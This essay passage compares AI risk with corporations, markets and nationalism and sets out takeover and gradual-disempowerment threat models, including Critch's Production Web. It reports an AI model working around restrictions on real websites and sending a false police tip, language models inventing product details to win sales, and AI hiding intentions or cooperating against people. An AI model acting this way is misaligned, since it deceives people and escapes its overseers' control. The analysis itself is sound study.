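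A risk factor can be more important than a direct risk if it contributes to several dangers. Suppose that ending nationalism would also make it easier to cooperate against engineered viruses, which lowers the risk by another 0.2 points, and on AI, which lowers it by 0.4. The total reduction is then 0.9 points, almost twice the reduction from abolishing nuclear weapons. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. He put the total risk at about one in six, so war between great powers accounted for more than one percentage point, although he put the direct risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%.

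Cremer and Kemp call the question "is this an existential risk?" naive. They would instead ask how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world, and by what plausible routes. They also doubt that anyone understands societies well enough to separate direct risks from indirect ones. Their question is better for deciding what to do, but the strong conclusion that these systems are existential risks in their own right still depends on the distinction between direct and indirect risks.

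### Published estimates

No experiment can measure the probability of an existential catastrophe, so the published figures are informed opinions. Older estimates covered all risks together. Cremer and Kemp report that Bostrom put the total at more than 25% in 2002, and that the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation an even chance of collapse or extinction by 2100. Ord estimated that natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes contribute at most 0.05% per century. If that is roughly right, nearly all the risk comes from things people make, which is a good reason to study why people make them.

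In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The table compares their median answers with Ord's.

| | Outcome | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Specialists (2022) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | No figure | 3% |
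| Superforecasters (2022) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.07% | No figure | 0.4% |

These figures are dated, especially for AI, because they predate all of today's leading models. Some later estimates cover one danger at a time. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2024 how likely a nuclear war was to kill more than 10 million people by 2045, the median nuclear specialist said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. John Halstead estimated in 2022 that the indirect effects of climate change had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. In 2024, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since his book and the risk from nuclear war had risen.

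Ord, the specialists and the superforecasters gave widely different estimates, but all considered AI at least five times as dangerous as nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp argued in 2021 that such rankings favor speculative dangers, because it is easier to imagine how an unbuilt machine might kill everyone than to trace the effects of a well-documented danger. Part of that objection is weaker now that capable AI exists, but claims about how it would go on to kill everyone still rest on argument rather than observation.

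None of these figures is an estimate for nationalism or markets. Adding a figure for nationalism to the list would count some of the risk from nuclear war twice. The estimates for AI probably also include some risk from competition between companies, since a forecaster who expects a reckless race will give a higher estimate.

### Who creates the risk?

Luke Kemp, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk* and *Climate Endgame*, argued in his 2021 BBC article *Agents of Doom* that a small number of powerful institutions produce most of the danger. The United States and Russia hold almost 90% of all nuclear weapons, and an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. The United States, China and the European Union account for more than half of all past carbon emissions. Only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced AI.

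Researchers who studied individuals and small groups reached similar conclusions. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (2020) modelled the steps somebody would have to complete to cause a global biological disaster, including having the idea, making the weapon, avoiding arrest and spreading it worldwide. In their model, most of the risk came from the few actors with large resources, because small groups, though more numerous, were likely to fail at some step. Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman (2023) found no terrorist group with both the desire and the ability to kill everyone. Jehn, who has reviewed this work, concludes that powerful institutions with bad incentives are a far greater threat than lone fanatics, and that these institutions need more democratic control.

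This evidence weakens the case for calling these systems "distributed". If a few governments and companies create most of the risk, critics know whom to protest against and whom to vote out. Some of the concentration, however, comes from how emissions are counted. Studies that trace most carbon emissions to about 100 fossil-fuel producers include emissions from the fuel that customers burn in their cars and homes. If one of those producers closed, its customers would probably buy from another. Nuclear weapons are different, because no third country could quickly replace the American or Russian arsenal.

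Kemp and Jehn think these institutions take risks because of profit and competition, not because they want to destroy the world. Their view is therefore compatible with the claim that a wider system is partly to blame. It still implies that a particular government or company may be the most practical place to begin.

### Would a system destroy its own members?

Markets need buyers and nationalism needs a nation, so one might expect these systems not to kill the people they depend on, whereas an AI might be able to operate without people.

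The usual reply is that selection has no foresight. The tumour cells that divide fastest crowd out the rest until the patient dies, and then they die too. In the same way, an industry's most careless firms can keep growing every year until one of them causes an accident that kills everybody.

But selection can produce restraint in some conditions. In 1950, Australian authorities released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had become common, because a rabbit that survived longer had more time to pass the virus on. There were millions of rabbits, so a strain that killed too quickly could lose out to a milder one. Humanity, however, has only one atmosphere and one world economy, so if a worldwide system destroys its members, no gentler rival survives elsewhere to replace it. The reply is therefore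 strongest for a sudden global disaster that nobody has experienced before.

The objection is more convincing for slower harms. A market that makes its customers poorer or kills them will lose sales long before they are all dead, and companies will notice. Famines and wars also give voters reasons to remove a government before the country is destroyed. Gradual disempowerment would weaken this protection, because a market that no longer needed human workers or customers could keep growing without them.

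The comparison with a tumour also leaves out that people can foresee danger. During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds to lengthen the monsoon and wash out enemy supply routes. In 1976, governments agreed on a treaty against using the weather as a weapon, and Cremer and Kemp think that it succeeded in curtailing further research. Governments acted without waiting for a catastrophe to select against the countries that tried it. The blindness of selection therefore shows only that a system might destroy its members if nobody intervenes.

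## What can an AI do that a corporation or a movement cannot?

Elon Musk once described an AI that picks strawberries so single-mindedly that it destroys civilisation and turns the surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technology companies already behave similarly, trying to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors while ignoring the consequences. He thought that their founders expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they run their own businesses that way, and that they are describing unchecked capitalism without realising it.

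### Chiang and Alexander

Chiang was puzzled that these imaginary AIs could solve problems no human could, yet never asked whether their plan was a good idea. Psychologists call the ability to question oneself in this way "insight", and Chiang concluded that corporations lack it too. Their employees have it, but capitalism rewards them for replacing their own judgement with the market's. One of his examples was Uber, which persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. He thought people should worry less about Google's DeepMind research division than about how hard it was to run an online business without Google.

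Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agreed that corporations and superintelligences are alike in one important way, which is that both could know what people value and do nothing about it. Facebook's employees know that friends enjoy meeting in person, but the company has no incentive to act on this.

Alexander denied that the likeness shows anything about whether AI is dangerous. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but nobody concludes that stars are the real power plants and that engineers will never build one. He also distrusted Chiang's use of people's psychology to explain their fear. By the same method, one could say that physicists imagined black holes because famous physicists take money that should go to the arts, yet black holes exist. Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the fear of AI, and the philosopher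 David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before technology billionaires did.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström took Alexander's side in *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018). He read Chiang as arguing that only capitalism is a real danger because capitalism exists and superintelligence does not, and he called this conclusion a non sequitur. The same reasoning would rule out preparing for a flood before it arrives.

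Some of Alexander's readers thought he and his allies had missed the point. On their reading, Chiang was warning about capitalism and using AI as an illustration, so he didn't need to show that AI was safe. But Chiang did tell people not to worry about DeepMind, and his evidence was thin. He pointed out that the methods behind the company's Go program did not work in the physical world, and that no robot could yet walk into a kitchen and scramble eggs.

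Chiang's argument about insight is better, and Alexander hardly answered it. The usual answer, which one of Alexander's readers sketched, is that anyone who steps back to judge a plan needs a standard to judge it by. Natural selection shaped humans to leave descendants. Many people understand this and use contraception anyway, because they don't want as many descendants as possible. A strawberry-picking AI might likewise understand that its makers never wanted the world to end, and not care. Neither essay settles whether training would produce such an AI. But if companies ignore human values whenever nobody pays them to care, as Chiang believes, that is a reason to fear that an AI they train for profit might ignore them too.

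Chiang has since questioned whether programs could keep designing better versions of themselves without end. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he also said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it.

### An old kind of superintelligence

E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, goes further than Chiang. In a talk in November 2025, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. One of his examples, in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, is the Japanese system of *kaizen*. Factories told workers on the production line how their step fitted into the whole process, and the workers found ways to improve it without anyone having to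 understand everything about making a car.

Weyl thinks digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lose the feedback that keeps them stable. The old superintelligences he compares AI to have always had people inside them, and an AI could differ from all of them by operating without people.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans make a narrower comparison, likening large models to markets and bureaucracies because all of these compress more information than anyone could read. A baker can learn from the price of wheat that it is scarce without knowing why. Compression also loses information. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks summed up the economy in a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market. Societies have learned to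 limit such damage with institutions like libel law for printers and deposit insurance for banks, and the four want similar ones for AI. They think the story of AI as a superintelligent agent "actively distracts" from this work.

Farrell and his co-authors wrote in March 2025 that large models "simply sample and generate text and images" and that making them bigger would not turn them into agents. That description is now outdated, because companies give models tools and leave them to carry out long tasks, sometimes with results nobody intended. But a model can be both an agent and a social technology. A chatbot that compresses what millions of people have written could homogenise culture, as Farrell and his co-authors fear, whether or not another copy of it is pursuing a plan.

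### What groups do badly

Yudkowsky's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, on Arbital, compares the two one ability at a time. Corporations are superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010 could have done little better than let its strongest player play. In 1999, more than 50,000 people voted online to choose moves against the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They played far better than most of them could have alone, but Kasparov still won.

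AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, explains the difference with three terms from Bostrom:

- **Speed superintelligence** thinks as a human does, but much faster. No number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute.
- **Collective superintelligence** combines many minds. Corporations come closest to this kind, although Bostrom reserved the term for something far more powerful than any existing group.
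- **Quality superintelligence** has better thoughts, whatever its speed. Ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity, as Einstein did.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, used a simple model to show why adding people to a team improves the quality of its ideas so little. In the model, each person suggests one idea and the team uses the best. The ideas' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about one in six ideas scores above 120.

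| People on the team | Average score of their best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 |

Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. A single mind whose ordinary ideas scored 200 would beat the whole million slightly more than half the time.

Miles thinks such a model overestimates corporations. People who trained together tend to think of the same things, so the thousandth person may add nothing new. The corporation also has to recognise the best idea when someone suggests it. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. If a junior employee had suggested that move to a committee of experts, the committee would probably have rejected it.

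However, the bell curve may underestimate how much groups gain from being larger. If a few people have ideas much better than the curve allows, adding members helps more, because a larger group is more likely to include one of those people.

Corporations are more clearly limited in speed. Miles distinguishes how much work a system completes in a given time from how long it takes to react. A company can complete a lot of work but reacts slowly, like a parcel full of hard drives that delivers an enormous amount of data but takes days to arrive. Hiring more people does not speed up work in which each step has to wait for the one before, and a company can never react faster than the people who make its decisions. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control corporations.

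Yudkowsky argues that a machine could gain power by thinking faster than people. Suppose one company's AI is two months ahead of its nearest rival and begins to improve itself. If it thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, it could do about 167 years of human thinking in those two months. Experiments, factories and negotiations would not speed up by the same factor, so the advantage would be largest in work that needs only thinking.

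### Organisations that improve themselves

The data scientist Sebastian Benthall thought these comparisons left out an organisation's computers, which he counted as part of it. In *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, Benthall (2012) answered Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an institute that studied AI risk. Muehlhauser had told him that organisations are less versatile than people and think with brains that have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse. Benthall replied that many organisations already own warehouses full of computers, and that they work to increase their own intelligence by hiring analysts, buying better software and paying for AI research. He added that organisations don't need every human ability. A company that drills for oil, for example, doesn't need to compose music.

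Yudkowsky thinks corporations take little interest in improving how they think. Few of them run internal prediction markets, where staff bet on questions like whether a project will finish on time, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. Corporations also cannot redesign the human brains that do most of their thinking.

Benthall's point has grown stronger since 2012, because AI companies now use their own models in their research. If the models count as part of the company, the most capable AI and the most capable corporation may be the same thing. But the extra ability comes from the models, so Benthall's reply does not show that a group of people could match them.

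AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects seven studies of groups of people, from 1924 to 2015. Groups usually did better than individuals:

- They got through mazes faster and with fewer wrong turns.
- They solved more logic problems, possibly in part because members caught one another's mistakes.
- Their average guess at an object's weight was better than individual guesses, and it improved as the group grew.
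- They were better at solving crosswords but not at making them.

In one study, groups of four were no better than pairs at a game like Twenty Questions. In another, groups of strangers were worse at spotting lies than groups whose members had worked together before, and AI Impacts mentions earlier research in which groups of strangers did no better than individuals. A 2010 study found that a group's performance depended more on how well its members coordinated than on how clever they were.

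These studies support the claim that groups can be cleverer than their members, but most of the groups were small and had short tasks, so the results are weak evidence about whether a company with 100,000 employees makes better decisions than its chief executive. A comment on the page suggests comparing companies with chess programs. A grandmaster who sees a modern chess program make a strange move should assume that the move is good. Nobody assumes the same about a company's strange decisions, and share prices often rise as soon as a company fires its chief executive and abandons a mistake that outsiders had noticed years before.

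A reader of AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* suggested that a clever enough arrangement of ordinary minds could imitate a greater one. Science may be the closest example. Einstein based general relativity on geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s, and a friend, Marcel Grossmann, helped him learn it. Riemann's idea took about sixty years to become part of Einstein's theory, so even if a society can produce ideas beyond any individual, it produces them slowly.

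### Two problems in mathematics

In 1859, Riemann proposed a precise limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Generations of mathematicians failed to prove this claim, known as the Riemann hypothesis. In early August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that Claude had also tried and failed, but had improved a related result. The hypothesis concerns an infinite set of numbers called zeros, and Claude raised the known minimum share that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

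On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

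MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. They worked together for months.

The second problem is a better test of what an AI can do without such guidance. An operator is a rule that moves the points of an infinite-dimensional space. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every well-behaved operator must keep the points of some smaller flat region inside that region. On 2 December, Anthropic released a proof that the answer is no. An internal version of Claude had constructed an operator with no such region, and Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. The proof passed three separate checking programs in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant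 subspace problem* (2026).

Here Claude succeeded where a large, clever and well-organised community had failed, though that community also helped. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports one number theorist's view that the proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Claude learned that mathematics from people, much as Farrell and his co-authors would expect.

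The result also does not show whether Claude's advantage lies in thinking better or in thinking more, because the Riemann proof is so long that it may require speed and patience as much as genius. Written versions run to more than 250,000 pages, which would take someone almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

Lean also removes one of the limits that Miles described. A committee can use only the ideas it recognises as good, but mathematicians can accept a proof before anybody understands it, because a program has checked each step. Most decisions can't be checked this way. If an AI proposed a brilliant strategy for preventing a war, nobody could run a program to find out whether it would work. An AI's superiority in mathematics therefore doesn't prove that it would have a similar advantage in politics or business.

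### People who refuse

Corporations depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Yudkowsky points out that even tobacco companies consist of humans, who might object to a plan to turn everyone into paperclips. Employees also have interests that differ from the company's. An executive who had a rival's chief executive killed would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to the shareholders.

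Some employees leak. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the cigarette company's documents, and newspapers published parts of them in 1994. Others disobey at the right moment. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were coming. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so.

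This protection is unreliable. Steinbeck's driver was probably right that another driver would have taken his place. A refusal works best when the person is hard to replace, as Petrov was that night, or when many people refuse together.

An AI could run thousands of copies of itself, which Yudkowsky expects to cooperate perfectly. If one copy were willing to do something terrible, the others probably would be too. The same uniformity could make people safer. Developers train current models to refuse certain requests, though nobody yet knows how to make that training fully reliable. If it were, every copy would refuse, and nobody could replace one with a more obedient copy.

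### Off switches

Chiang complained that people who fear AI always assume it will have no off switch, just as there are too few controls on technology companies. Corporations do have off switches. In 2002, a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded documents about the energy company Enron. The firm stopped auditing public companies within months, and most of its 85,000 employees left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but Andersen never recovered. Its clients hired other accountants, so the market for audits survived.

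Nobody can switch off a movement. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of Poland in 1795 and ruled it for 123 years, but Polish nationalism outlasted all three empires.

An AI is easier to stop than a corporation or a movement as long as it runs only on its developer's computers. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which it could do without anyone's permission.

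An off switch is useful only if somebody knows when to press it. In one of these cases, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police complained that nobody detected and reported it for two months. An AI that hid its intentions could go undetected for longer, and a fast one could do more in that time.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people kept sharing them. A published model can therefore persist somewhat as a movement does. Unlike a movement, it needs computers and electricity, which a government could restrict for the largest models. It also does not improve unless somebody retrains it, whereas Polish nationalism changed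 with every generation.

### Why haven't corporations destroyed the world?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, applies the usual argument about AI to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that humanity would want. They are also more capable than any individual, so by this argument they should gather power until they control the future, and they should already have destroyed us. Yet they have caused only problems that people can more or less manage, so the argument must be wrong or incomplete.

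One reply is that corporations, unlike a superintelligence, need human employees, are not clever enough, or have departments with conflicting aims. Grace anticipates this and answers that the argument about AI must then include these differences and show that they matter. Yudkowsky tries to do this with his list of differences. It includes facts about software, such as the ability to copy a program exactly, and predictions, such as that an AI could design its own organisms and no longer need people.

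Grace doubts that greater intelligence always wins. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but do not rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Even a superintelligence probably could not forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. Humans are the obvious counterexample, since we decide whether many other species survive. Our advantage comes from language and accumulated knowledge as well as individual intelligence, but an AI has access to language and accumulated knowledge too.

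*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that Grace chose the wrong comparison. Governments are the most powerful human organisations, and they have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them. Companies might have done the same if governments had let them. The history of the East India Company supports this suggestion. Founded as a trading company in 1600, it had an army of about 260,000 men by 1803, roughly twice the size of Britain's, and ruled much of India. The British government, which was stronger, gradually took control of the company and ended its rule in 1858.

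Yudkowsky notes that rival companies, governments and trading partners, all equally clever and fast, keep each corporation in check. *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways* explains how AI might escape such checks. If progress comes in occasional leaps, the leading system could pull far ahead of everyone else. Even if progress is smooth, many AI systems might at some point become able to cooperate against people. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, partly because they disagree about whether AI will develop as gradually as farming and industry did.

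The record of corporations also provides only limited reassurance. If they had a 0.1% chance each year of causing an existential catastrophe, the risk over a century would be almost 10%, but humanity would still have about an 82% chance of surviving 200 years of them. Our survival so far is therefore strong evidence against the claim that powerful agents with the wrong goals almost always destroy us, but weak evidence against a risk of one in ten per century. Grace similarly concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

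### Does one fear crowd out another?

Farrell and his co-authors think talk of superintelligent agents distracts from real problems. Yudkowsky makes the opposite complaint, that calling corporations "the real danger" derails discussion of AI unless the speaker first shows that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. Chiang considered whether technology companies were spreading fear of AI to distract from their own behaviour, and decided that the fear was probably genuine.

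Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes and how serious these would be.

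The headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons and did not appear in a larger experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

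The experiments showed people only five headlines and measured what they said straight afterwards. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether fear of extinction draws money, expertise or lawmakers' time away from other problems. The experiments also compared two kinds of worry about AI, and nobody had to choose between worrying about AI and worrying about capitalism, so Chiang's larger complaint remains untested.

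### Property by property

Social systems also have advantages over an AI. A corporation can own land and sue people, and a movement can fill a parliament or an army with people who believe in it. An AI would have to earn or steal that kind of power, or work through people who already have it.

| | Corporation | Market or movement | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Reacts no faster than the people who decide | Panics can spread in hours, but beliefs often take years to change | Thinks much faster than people at many tasks, but still has to wait for experiments and factories |
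| Best ideas | Someone has to think of them and managers have to recognise them | Can spread without anyone understanding why they work | Has solved problems that defeated mathematicians, with less evidence of an advantage in politics |
| Copying | Has to hire and train people | Spreads from person to person and changes on the way | Exact copies, as many as the available chips can run |
| Self-improvement | Can buy better tools but not redesign its employees' brains | Trial, error and imitation | Can help design its successors, at a disputed pace |
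| Need for people | High, and they can refuse or leak | High, because it consists of buyers or believers | Needs people to supply chips and electricity, at least for now |
| Legal and social standing | Owns property and signs contracts | Movements can win votes and loyalty | None of its own |
| Off switch | A court or regulator can close it | None | Simple on the developer's computers, but none once the weights are public |
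| Track record | Centuries of harm and benefit, without an existential catastrophe | The same, over a longer period | Only a few years of capable systems |

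## What happens when AI replaces the people inside these systems?

In Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, the bank needed a man to drive the tractor that evicted its tenants. If the tractor had driven itself, the tenant would have had nobody to argue with. Markets, states and movements have always had to employ, feed or persuade people. Some researchers think AI could remove that need, and that these systems might then do much more harm.

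*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the best-known version of this argument. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as machines replace the people in them step by step. This can happen without any AI seizing power or anyone intending it.

### Why these systems have served people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People partly keep these systems that way on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. People also influence them without planning to, because the systems need human work and thought to run. A government whose people are ill and uneducated collects less tax, and a ruler whose soldiers will not fire on a crowd has to negotiate with it. This unplanned influence is easy to overlook because no society has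 ever been without it.

As AI does more of the work, people lose their unplanned influence and some of their deliberate influence, since a boycott has little effect on a company that sells mainly to other machines. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. El and Zou's language models, for example, invented product details when trained to win sales. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, because companies can use money to change laws in ways that bring them more money. Eventually people might be unable to control resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues would count this loss of influence as an existential catastrophe.

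| | What it needs from people now | What AI could supply | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, decisions and spending | Labour, management and trade between automated companies | Wages, and the power to strike or shop elsewhere |
| State | Taxes, officials, police and soldiers | Revenue from AI companies, automated administration and security | The power to withhold work or refuse orders |
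| Culture | People to create ideas and pass them on | Articles, films, advice and companionship | Some protection from ideas that ruin those who hold them |

An ideology that persuaded all its followers to stop eating would die out with them, so the ideas that survive are mostly ones people can hold while making a living. But AI could keep spreading an idea no matter what the idea did to the people who believed it.

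History supports only part of this argument. People can be needed and still be mistreated, as enslaved people were. Most pensioners no longer work, yet governments in rich democracies try hard not to offend them, because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and who staff the police and the army. No country has yet tested how well votes protect people when almost nobody works.

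### A state that taxes machines

Income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of the American federal government's revenue, so the government has a strong interest in people having jobs. If a country raises 100 in tax, 80 from wages and 20 from companies, and AI then replaces half the workers, the tax on wages falls to 40. If the government raises taxes on AI companies until total company taxes reach 80, it has 120 to spend.

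At first everyone could be better off, because the government can afford to support the unemployed. But two-thirds of its revenue now comes from a few companies. A new school used to pay for itself through the taxes of the workers it trained, but a power station for data centres now brings in more. The AI companies can also threaten to move abroad, which would damage the budget more than a general strike.

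The government also uses AI to replace officials, police officers and soldiers, which saves money and removes the people who might have refused an order. Elections continue, but AI companies pay for campaigns, and AI writes much of the news voters read and the advice ministers receive. When a later government cuts benefits, the unemployed can protest, but they can't strike because they have no jobs. A change that began in the economy has also weakened people's influence over the state and culture.

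Kulveit and colleagues warn that fixing one system can shift the burden to another. Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would make up for lost wages, but people would then depend even more on being able to control the state that pays them.

They compare this future to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or other natural resources. The evidence on them is mixed. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that greater dependence on oil had not generally made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. But even the richest oil state has needed human soldiers, so none of them shows what a government would do if it didn't need people at all.

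### The ascended economy and the Production Web

Scott Alexander described an early version of this idea in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagined a company that makes electric car batteries. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the customers want to drive their children to football practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines because each change raises profits. An automated fund then buys the shares, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies, and the economy keeps growing without benefiting anyone.

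Alexander doubted parts of his own story. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones sell to those companies, so he thought an economy without people could form only by accident. One company might trade mining robots for steel while another traded steel for mining robots, and the two could expand forever without a human customer. Small errors might also add up. If 100 companies stood between a mine and its final customers, and each passed on 99% of what the next one wanted, only about 37% would be left at the end. He did not expect either to happen, because he thought a superintelligence would arrive before anyone could build such an economy.

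Critch credits Alexander with the idea of the ascended economy. His own version, the Production Web, appears in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*:

1. Companies buy AI software that advises their managers, and discover that it can do almost all of the managers' work.
2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so the others automate too.
3. Automated companies in construction, materials and manufacturing trade with one another faster than people can follow. Eventually they can run without supplies from anyone else.
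4. They replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages, and sell people a wealth of goods at very low prices.
5. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and courts see no harm to consumers. Even the boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just keeping it happy.
6. People finally realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, but they now depend on them for basic needs and cannot stop them.
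7. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch also describes a version in which engineers lose their jobs before managers, and another in which banks automate instead of being left behind. In that version, some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or decline. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards faster production, regardless of who automates.

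One reader thought this argument overstated how efficient companies are. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to dealing with machines. Such delays would give people more time to react but would not necessarily change the trend.

### Would the machines still serve their owners?

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, raised a deeper objection in the comments, asking why any company would maximise production if its AI was aligned with its shareholders. An aligned company would also automate and trade as fast as it could, but it would then use the proceeds for its owners, who need food and oxygen. Christiano concluded that the machines in the story must be badly misaligned, and that the scenario is dangerous only because they are.

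Critch replied by describing an automated chief executive that regularly checks its decisions with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the machine to check less often. The machine warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Boards at other companies do the same, and each wishes the others would stop, but they cannot reach an agreement. On Critch's account, each machine does what its owners ask, and the owners' failure to bargain with one another causes the disaster.

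Christiano did not accept that such a machine was aligned. A machine that keeps its owners content while drifting further from what they want, and knows that its actions will lead to their deaths, is what alignment research is supposed to prevent.

They also disagreed about how much it costs to preserve human values. Suppose everyone else saves 99% of their income, while you save 95% and spend the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that your share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. You would then be about 5,000 times richer. Keeping people safe and comfortable would take a tiny part of such an economy, so companies that cared about people could compete almost as well as those that did not.

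Critch agreed that the long-run loss was tiny, but worried about the early years. Suppose two cultures want to preserve human values, but a group within one of them cares only about efficiency. That group helps its culture pull ahead, so the other culture develops a similar group. Because the two groups want something simple, they can easily work together while their cultures are still arguing about which should lead. Christiano asked why the groups would work together, since an American manufacturer that gave its trade secrets to a Chinese rival would lose business. Competition should eliminate companies that cooperate this way.

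As with the careful and careless firms, the outcome depends on how much more slowly companies that care about people would grow than those that don't. Christiano expects the gap to be small once AI is aligned. If alignment itself requires a lot of resources, the gap could be large, and he would expect competition to cause much of the damage that Critch describes.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that governments would let matters go so far. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce about 40% of the world's economic output and an even larger share of the output of the AI and computing industries. He argued that these powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much smaller threats than extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger. In 2021, Critch still put the chance of a race between cultures ending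 in human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single power. He had already lowered both estimates because people had begun to discuss the dangers more openly.

### Many agents instead of one

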